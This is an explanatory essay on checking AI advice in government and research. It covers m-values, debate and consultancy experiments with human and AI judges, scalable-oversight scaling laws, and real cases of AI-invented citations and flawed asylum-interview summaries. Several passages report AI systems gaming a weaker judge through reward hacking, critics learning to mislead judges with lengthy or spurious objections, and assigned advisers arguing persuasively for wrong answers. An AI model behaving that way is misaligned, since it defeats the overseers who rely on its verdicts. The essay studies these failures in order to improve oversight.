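Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. Let t be the reported result, and T the result of an analysis picked at random from those that pass review. Then

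m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

If the ministry has 1,000 acceptable analyses of tutoring and 20 of them find a gain of at least four months, a report of four months has an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The more familiar p-value accounts for chance variation in the data but takes the analysis as given, so a result can have a very low p-value and still be unusual among acceptable analyses. For example, one human team reported a highly significant negative effect of immigration that had an m-value of only 0.03.

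Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool as the AI analysts, about 5% would have. Miao and colleagues see the excess as consistent with selective reporting. The human teams may also have had good reasons to use methods that the AI analysts rarely tried.

A low m-value doesn't make an analysis wrong. If 980 of the 1,000 tutoring analyses counted only pupils who attended most sessions, the 20 that counted everyone offered a place would look extreme, although the ministry would learn more from them about a national programme. The m-value depends on which analysts' work is used for comparison, and they may all tend to use the same method.

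Gao and Xiao's approach relies less on analysts' preferences. One AI agent lists the possible choices for a study, and a second rules out the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. Other agents then run the analyses and check the code. The researchers tested this on ten published studies from a management journal, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. In one study, all 216 analyses found an effect in the same direction as the published one, though it was about half as large without some questionable adjustments. In another, 78% of the analyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

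Counting the analyses that support a conclusion can still be misleading. In a third study, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an apparent effect before the treatment had started, so something other than the treatment was probably influencing the results.

The researchers didn't choose the ten studies at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often published research is fragile. The verdicts also depend partly on the AI model. When an OpenAI model repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten studies. On one of the others, it never proposed an adjustment that the first set of agents had made in every analysis. As a result, 46% of its analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% of the first set's analyses. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of choices from several models.

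## Experiments with judges helped by debate or an AI assistant

An official who sees the full range of analyses still has to decide which to believe. Researchers have tested whether debate or an AI assistant helps people make such decisions, nearly always with questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

### The usual design and the first results

In a typical experiment, each question has two possible answers, one of which is right. The judge lacks something needed to identify it, such as specialist knowledge or a text that only the AI systems can read. Some judges follow a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Others get consultancy, in which a single copy argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers usually assign that answer and make it the wrong one half the time. They then compare how often the judges in each group choose the right answer,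 and sometimes include a group that got no help.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable language model before answering exam questions and questions about long passages. These people did better than either the model or people working alone. The first tests of debate used very short debates and found no clear benefit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about a story that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were AIs, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question.

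The debaters in both experiments could see evidence that the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Debate may therefore have helped judges partly by finding the right sentence for them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker AI models as judges on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

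### Why beating consultancy isn't enough

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half of the time is a poor stand-in for a real adviser. Suppose an adviser would answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly when asked directly. If judges get 60 right after consultancy and 70 after debate, debate is better than consultancy, but an official would do better still by accepting every answer the adviser gave.

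Open consultancy is a harder baseline because the model chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

Judges' accuracy on the questions that the adviser gets wrong matters as well as their overall accuracy. An official who accepts all the advice never catches a mistake, and a developer can't train an adviser on verdicts that are always favourable.

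### When people know that the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues first reanalyzed the data from Bowman and colleagues. On the exam questions, people who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may have come from people using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and they will know fewer such things as models improve. It doesn't explain the gain on the questions about long passages.

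In a new study, 192 people each answered four questions about medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban, with help from an older OpenAI model. They knew that the model was usually right, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which is similar to a single-round debate. Everyone then questioned the model freely.

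Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The model was wrong on one question for each of the 192 participants, and people reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. In 40 of the 72, they had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. In another 20, the model had changed its answer to the right one. But people also failed to accept the model's answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right, which is why they scored lower than the model alone.

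Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. They did better mainly on questions that the model got wrong, where an official most needs help. The overall difference may be due to chance, since each group gave only 384 answers. A study would need about 2,000 answers per group to detect a four-point difference reliably.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 also gave half the freelancers a list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The study collected enough answers to show that a gain of even two points from the list was unlikely. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert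 in a useful direction, so a better assistant might have helped more.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each question they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. People may have become more confident each time they confirmed one of GPT-4's statements, even if that statement didn't settle the question. Every line of the tutoring report is true, so an official who checks it line by line could make the same mistake.

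Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, though we can't conclude much from a group of ten.

The official sees the adviser's recommendation on the first page, before she has checked anything. Writing down her own estimate first probably wouldn't be enough, because the participants in both studies did that. The ministry could instead ask a colleague to judge a debate without telling him which side the adviser favours. Recchia and colleagues warn that even this may fail if the judge can guess what the adviser would say.

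### Claims that people already have views on

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to policy. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. Someone who strongly supports masks could easily get that wrong. GPT-4o acted as the debaters or the consultant, with sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions.

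Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61% before and 60% after. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for judges with mainstream views, because consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63% to 56%. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

The table separates the consultancy sessions by whether the judge and the consultant started out on the right side.

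| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

About half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer when the consultant argued against it. Overall, judges were right about 84% of the time with a consultant that was right and 37% with one that was wrong. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. Judges would do better with debate only if the consultant was right less than about 70% of the time. But the ministry doesn't know how often its adviser is right about questions like tutoring, and a debate gives it some protection if the adviser isn't right very often.

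Debate also made human judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50%. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims too, but only with AI judges.

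Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their questions were about technologies that few people know well. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy.

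Part of the rise may not reflect better judgement. A debate that only confused people into guessing at random would still have raised their accuracy from 41% to 50%. The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes them harder to compare. And 58% is low compared with the 84% to 93% that five commercial models, all weaker than the debaters, scored on the same kind of question without a debate. A participant who asked one of those models would probably have done much better. But the facts were most likely in the models' training data, which wouldn't be true of the effects of a programme that the ministry hasn't started.

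Groups of people did better. When the researchers combined the separate judgements of people who had read the debates, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. The ministry could copy this by having several officials judge a debate separately before they talk about it. However, the participants began with different beliefs, and colleagues in one department may not.

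### Dividing the work between people and AI

People may be more useful if they check only what the AI system is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers had reliable answers from high-quality raters. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among ordinary raters.

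The fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human vote. This left only 280 sentences for people to decide, and they were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining human and AI verdicts this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found.

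Raters did worse when they also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, because they relied on the AI too much. Zhang and colleagues note a similar result in an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), where AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

In a talk about this research, Sophie Bridgers explained that average accuracy can hide what she called over-trust, where an assistant makes raters worse on the questions it gets wrong even though it raises their overall accuracy. Raters can also trust an assistant too little and miss some of the right answers it gives them.

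The best kind of help also changed as the raters became more practised. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. An assistant that helps a new official could therefore hinder an experienced one, so the ministry would have to keep testing it.

This division of work depends on the AI system being unsure when it is wrong. If it gave the same wrong verdict in all 50 ratings, no person would see the sentence. The raters also checked one sentence at a time, and the slanted tutoring report would easily pass that check.

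Saunders and colleagues (2020) tested a way of dividing the work closer to amplification, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges could flag some of the bad arguments, but Zhang and colleagues note that the judges' verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Weaker AI models as judges

AI judges let researchers run thousands of debates, and developers need them for training. Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges programming and logic problems. A stronger model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, where the stronger model defended its own solution with no critic.

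The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 75% of solutions were right, a judge that approved all of them would be 75% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 43%. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Debate did beat the harder baseline here, but the judges were AI models and the problems had definite answers.

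In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on a critic, as Elasky and colleagues suggest.

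A single critique produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The ministry could try asking a second AI system for one critique of the tutoring report before paying for a full debate. The ministry may gain less than these judges did, because an objection that city trials may not apply to rural schools is much harder to test than a claimed bug, which a programmer can check by running the example that supposedly breaks the code.

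Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge their debates. The table shows how often six of these models were right before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Judges that already answer most questions correctly on their own have little room to improve, and a debate can still lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

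Panels of AI judges were no safer. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve it, and requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels made up of one model, a lone judge who was right gave in more often than a lone judge who was wrong (26% versus 18% of the time with three judges). The reverse was true in panels of different models, but those judges also had different personas, so Carro and colleagues can't say which difference helped.

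### Training with a critic

The experiments so far prompted already-trained models to debate. During training, a model also has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method on mathematics problems. A Gemini model learned to write solutions that the judge, a weaker Gemini model, would approve. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received a higher reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

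Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. It also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability may be more useful than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall and training should stop.

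The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Length also seemed to help AI persuade people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

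The judge's task in mathematics was simple in one respect, because the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right. A judge of the tutoring report would also have to weigh what the report left out, and 150 words might not be enough for a critic to explain why an omission matters.

### When the adviser is much more capable than the judge

A method that works today could fail once advisers are further ahead of their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied this with models of different ability in debate and three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system. They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven.

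They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one, much as in recursive reward modelling. For a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three contests. The estimates for all four were lower at larger gaps. These are projections from fitted curves, and nobody has run such a chain on real policy advice.

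In the debates themselves, more capable judges did better, while making the debaters more capable changed little. Recchia and colleagues point out, however, that the questions never got harder. A more capable judge may simply have known more of the answers. An adviser that becomes more capable than the official will also work on questions that she finds harder. To show whether debate still works in that situation, an experiment would need to vary both the capability gap between debaters and judge and the difficulty of the questions.

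### What a test of advice would need

In most of these experiments, something could settle the dispute, such as a quotation, a journal article or a test of whether a program works. But the evidence on tutoring is spread over many studies, and some relevant trials may never have been run. An experiment that better resembled advice would give both sides the same twenty trials and let them run their own analyses, and the judge would have to decide which analysis answers her question.

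The debaters would also have to be more like the ones the ministry should worry about. In the experiments with human judges, researchers told ordinary models which side to defend, and developers train such models to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop their two debaters drifting towards the same position. A model trained to win might defend a false answer more skilfully, as the critics in the training experiments learned to do. It could also choose which false claim to make. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims, so their results are little evidence of how judges would do against a debater that looks for the claims they are worst at judging.

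Assigning sides creates another problem, because on some questions no capable model would disagree with the right answer unless told to. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) avoids this by using only questions that two strong models had already answered differently. It compares debate with a procedure in which the two models try to work out the truth together. The tutoring question would suit this test because two advisers could reach different conclusions on their own. But if both tend to say what the minister wants to hear, cooperating might just help them agree on the wrong answer.

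Researchers still need a way to score the judges, and one proxy for the right answer is what experts conclude. In Bridgers' description, the raters know less than the AI assistant, which knows less than the experts, so researchers can see whether the assistant brings the raters closer to the experts' level. For tutoring, specialists in education trials could agree beforehand on what the twenty trials support. Officials would then judge the question with a debate, with a single adviser, or alone. This method only covers questions on which the specialists agree, and it would mark an official wrong for avoiding a mistake that all the specialists made.

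Finished research that the model hasn't seen would give researchers correct answers that don't depend on expert opinion. Two advisers could debate what a recent tutoring trial found, and the official would give a probability before reading the result. The most important comparison would be between her Brier score and that of the adviser's own forecast. Researchers would need many trials, though, because telling 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 judgements per group, and more if many of the judgements are about the same few trials. A good forecast also wouldn't settle whether smaller gaps between rich and poor pupils are worth £400 million.

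For that part of the decision, researchers could split officials between the two tutoring reports and let some in each half also follow a debate. If debate works, the two halves' decisions should be more similar among officials who followed a debate than among those who didn't. Officials could still agree on a bad decision if neither debate covered the shortage of tutors, so the researchers should also record whether a debater mentions it.

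## Cases in government and research where AI work was checked

Governments and scientists already act on AI work without waiting for such experiments, and some of that work has turned out to be wrong. Whether anyone noticed the errors has depended largely on what they could compare the work with. Anyone can look up a reference, an official with the original documents can check a summary, and software can check some mathematical proofs. But the only check on a judgement about what a set of results means may be a specialist's opinion.

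### References that anyone can look up

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after the cabinet had approved it twice, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The civil rights group Article One then wrote that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were invented by AI, and the news outlet News24 reported that some of the journals didn't exist. According to ITWeb, the communications department investigated only after the news report and confirmed that some sources were fictitious.

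By 28 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, had withdrawn the draft. He thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he also admitted the department had missed the citations before publication.

The news site iAfrica describes this as the first time a government formally withdrew an official document over content invented by AI, and lists several earlier cases that had less drastic outcomes.

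| Document | Who found the problem | What they found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | A civil rights group and journalists | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | The minister withdrew it |
| Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system, July 2025 | An academic, through a journalist | Invented references and quotations | Deloitte corrected it and repaid part of its fee |
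| Deloitte's health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada | The news outlet The Independent | Invented citations | Deloitte corrected it |
| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | University researchers | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one of them | ENISA admitted the errors |
| The US government's report on children's health, May 2025 | Journalists | Studies that don't exist, and wrong authors and journals | The White House called these formatting issues, and a revised version appeared within hours |

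In each case, the public learned of the errors after publication, from people outside the organisation responsible. Checking the references beforehand would have been fairly quick. At five minutes each, South Africa's 67 sources would have taken about five and a half hours and ENISA's 492 footnotes about a week. Checking just 20 references at random in each document would have given an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six invented sources in the South African draft, and a 67% chance of finding at least one of ENISA's wrong footnotes.

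The Australian case shows how little a buyer may know about the work it pays for. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025, and its errors emerged in August, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. A welfare academic had taken concerns about the report to a journalist, who contacted the department. In emails that DEWR later released, a senior official asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the same day.

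Deloitte admitted that generative AI tools had introduced errors into its report's footnotes and reference list. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that the firm refunded just over A$97,000, about 22% of the price. Australia's finance department admitted at a parliamentary hearing that it had also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

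It is harder to say what the errors imply about the rest of the review. In RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a department spokesman says the substance stands and the recommendations haven't changed. A critic replies that nobody can trust the recommendations, because an AI system did the core analysis and Deloitte didn't disclose this at first.

An invented reference shows that nobody looked it up properly, which is a good reason to doubt the other checks too, but it can't settle that dispute. A recommendation can be right even if its footnote is wrong, and testing the analysis would require someone to repeat it, not just replace the footnote. A careful adviser could also avoid invented references entirely. Every study in the tutoring report exists, so the report would pass a reference check whichever way it was slanted.

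Sometimes the only sign of AI use is a trace left by the software. The Washington Post found the marker "oaicite", which often indicates ChatGPT, attached to web addresses in the American health report. Robert Karl, an academic who reviewed the UK Home Office's country information on Colombia, found links that had passed through ChatGPT, according to the immigration law site EIN. He judged the sources generally good and recommended more openness about the use of AI. Such a trace shows that somebody probably used an AI system to find a source, but not that the source is bad. It also takes only seconds to remove.

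### Summaries that officials can compare with the originals

An AI summary can look accurate but leave out something important, which is harder to prove than an invented source. People partly checked the output of the UK government's Consult tool, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These are the government's figures, as reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The government thinks wider use could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

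The experts' 22 hours work out to about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they can't have read them all. If they spent the whole time rereading responses at one a minute, they covered 1,320, or about 2.6%. That would be plenty to measure how often the tool puts a response under the wrong theme, but not enough to find every theme it missed.

Suppose the ministry consults the public about tutoring, and 20 of the 50,000 responses come from rural head teachers who explain that no qualified tutor lives within an hour's drive. A random sample of 1,320 responses would include none of those 20 about 59% of the time. A checker who saw one might find it filed under "staffing", agree with that theme, and move on.

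Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check whether the themes are accurate. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries more about the responses themselves, because AI makes it easy to flood a consultation with objections. If a tutoring company generated 30,000 of the responses, the experts could compare every summary with its original, find no mistakes, and still give the minister a false picture of public opinion.

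The Home Office uses AI summaries in asylum decisions, which have serious consequences for applicants. One tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Another finds and summarises policy information about the applicant's country. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that technical specialists in the pilots reviewed every interview summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information.

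Decision-makers who received the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. The department also checked a sample of decisions from both groups, and a similar share of each met its standard. None of the reasons reviewers gave for failing a decision involved the tool.

That is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already approved, but it is weaker evidence about the tool in ordinary use, because the worst summaries never reached a decision-maker. The 23 minutes also covers only the decision-makers' time. If a specialist needs longer than that to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, checking every summary would take more time than the tool saves.

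The pilot had other limits, most of which the evaluation acknowledges. It reports that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this is probably six people. None of the people interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since the people Costello and colleagues tested found a misleading AI model about as unbiased as an accurate one.

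Some users complained that the summaries didn't cite where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Page numbers would let a decision-maker confirm a point in seconds, but they wouldn't reveal omissions. If an applicant said that soldiers had threatened her brother and the summary left this out, the decision-maker would have no reason to look for it in the transcript.

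### How much a 0.3% sample can find

All asylum caseworkers have been able to use the summary tool since April 2026. In October the campaign group Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that these checks found a higher error rate than the pilot did. Its evidence comes from ministers' answers and letters and from freedom of information requests. The group wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it isn't neutral, but the government hadn't volunteered this information.

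At that rate, experts check 30 of every 10,000 summaries. If 9% are flawed, as in the pilot, the experts would find about three of the 900 flawed summaries, and the other 897 would go to decision-makers.

A small sample can show how often a tool goes wrong, and the number of checks matters much more than the percentage of outputs checked. If three out of 30 checked summaries were flawed, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 26%. With about 800 checks, the Home Office could estimate a 9% error rate to within two percentage points. It would need about 600 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a rarer error that affects 1 summary in 200.

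The government relies mainly on its decision-makers to catch the remaining errors. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) says that the tool can't decide a claim and that decision-makers have to read all the evidence themselves. Regular quality checks on decisions cover whether they considered every document. At the time of the answer, experts were still testing the policy search tool, and staff could report its errors to a dedicated inbox. The Home Office was arranging the same for the summaries.

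UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that the Home Office later responded to Open Rights Group's criticism by saying that trained specialists make the decisions. It also said that it evaluates the tools regularly and plans to publish updated results.

An error in a summary will seldom do much harm if decision-makers read every transcript closely, but *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by John Tuckett, the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found that they were under heavy pressure to work quickly. The inspection took place in 2025, before the general release of the summary tool. In its survey of decision-makers, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work and 2% said quality. About 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Someone who is behind on a target may be tempted to read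 the summary instead of the transcript, and the quality check might not catch this, because a decision letter can mention a document that its writer barely read.

The inspectors also found problems with the checking itself. Technical specialists score a sample of asylum decisions, and senior caseworkers then check the specialists' work. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of these second checks on decisions were satisfactory. The department calculated that 62% of decisions in that period met its quality standard, while the inspectors calculated 54%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Without an agreed baseline, it is hard to measure how an AI tool affects the quality of decisions.

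Even when the scores are agreed, they can be presented in different ways. The inspectors found that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, 40% contained serious errors but probably had the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong. The Home Office had sent ministers a plan to relabel the middle group as "correct decisions with errors" in its public reporting. It could then truthfully say that 94% of decisions were correct, rather than that 54% were satisfactory. People made nearly all of these decisions, but a ministry that publishes an error rate for its AI adviser would face the same choice.

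Outsiders can't easily do the checking instead. The Home Office refused a request for more information about how it had evaluated the pilots. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the law allowed the refusal, partly because the information concerned policymaking and partly because others had provided it in confidence.

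### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Anyone can rerun the check without having to trust OpenAI or understand the proof.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. A person still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Suppose the claim is that every school timetable of a certain type is free of clashes, but the formal version accidentally describes a type of timetable that can't exist. The statement is then true only because there is no such timetable to contain a clash, and Lean will accept the proof. A mathematician can usually catch this by reading the statement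 and its definitions, which are often far shorter than the proof. Lean also can't determine whether the theorem is new or interesting.

OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Specialists have to check these by reading the argument. If 300 of the 722 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took two days to check, one mathematician would need more than two and a half years. Careful reading can also miss errors, as it did with the main theorem about prover-estimator debate.

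Very little policy advice could go through this kind of check. The ministry could verify the tutoring programme's budget by computer, and perhaps the code for the statistical analysis. But nobody can write "tutoring would work in rural schools" as a formal statement that follows from agreed premises.

### Research that only specialists can judge

The AI system Kosmos analyses data, searches the scientific literature and writes reports on what it finds. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked independent scientists to grade 102 statements from these reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% accurate. They accepted 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings and interpreted them.

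This last figure comes from about 19 statements, so the true rate could be roughly 36% to 77%. Still, one would expect this pattern if AI is easier to train on checkable work. An official who checks a random sample of statements from a report could overestimate the reliability of its recommendation, because most of the sample would be about data and earlier studies, while the recommendation belongs to the weakest type.

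*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, and the papers' own authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the questions.

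The authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already spent months on the same questions. But they may have preferred their own approach, and two projects are far too few to estimate how often AI research fails. The ministry would also have difficulty finding such people. Someone who had already worked out whether national tutoring would succeed could judge the adviser's report very well, but would also make the report unnecessary.

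Specialists have less to do when researchers set a numerical goal. In work by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), automated researchers pursued measurable targets, which is the type of research Carlsmith would automate first. People can use a score to check whether such a system got closer to its target, without having to follow its reasoning. Somebody still has to decide whether the target was good. For example, an AI adviser that had to maximise average test scores might do so very well without considering the poorest pupils.

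A dispute from September 2026 concerns who made a discovery. Anthropic said its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A laboratory can test whether the enzymes behave as described, but this wouldn't show where the idea came from. That would require comparing the group's unpublished notes with a record of what the model received and when.

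Whether a model found an idea alone or repeated its users' unpublished work affects its track record as well as who gets the credit, because repeating an idea shows less ability than finding it. In this case, the people who had done the earlier work knew about the model's result and spoke up. If an adviser took an idea from an obscure report and the report's author never heard about it, the judge would probably give the adviser too much credit.

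### Why known failures are mostly the obvious ones

Invented references are among the easiest problems to find in AI advice, so these cases could make them seem like the main one. A journalist can prove in an afternoon that a journal doesn't exist, and ministers can't dispute it. But a misleading choice of analysis takes a specialist weeks to uncover, and the adviser's defenders can then say that reasonable people disagree.

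Suppose governments publish 100 AI-assisted reports. Ten contain invented references, and 40 contain an analytic choice that most specialists would reject if they looked closely. If someone notices the invented references 60% of the time and the bad choices 2% of the time, the public would hear about six reports with invented references and about one with a bad choice, even though bad choices are four times as common.

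Estimating the total number of failures from the public cases requires knowing how likely people were to notice each one. One known case would suggest about five in total if people notice 20% of them, and about 50 if they notice 2%. The known failures also can't show that AI reports are worse than human ones, because human authors get references wrong too, and journalists don't cover reports for having correct references.

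Asylum decisions show a similar effect in human work. Applicants have reason to appeal a wrong refusal but not a wrong grant of asylum. One Home Office unit reviews some refusals before the appeal hearing, and 74% of those it withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. Another team found weak grants when it looked for them in a sample of 47 grants in 2025. Of these, 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision, which made them likely to be wrong.

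Routine sampling of both grants and refusals had classed only 6% as probably wrong. The special exercise was small, and its reviewers may have applied a different standard, so it doesn't prove the routine figure wrong. But a minister's view of how well the system was working would depend heavily on which figure they saw.

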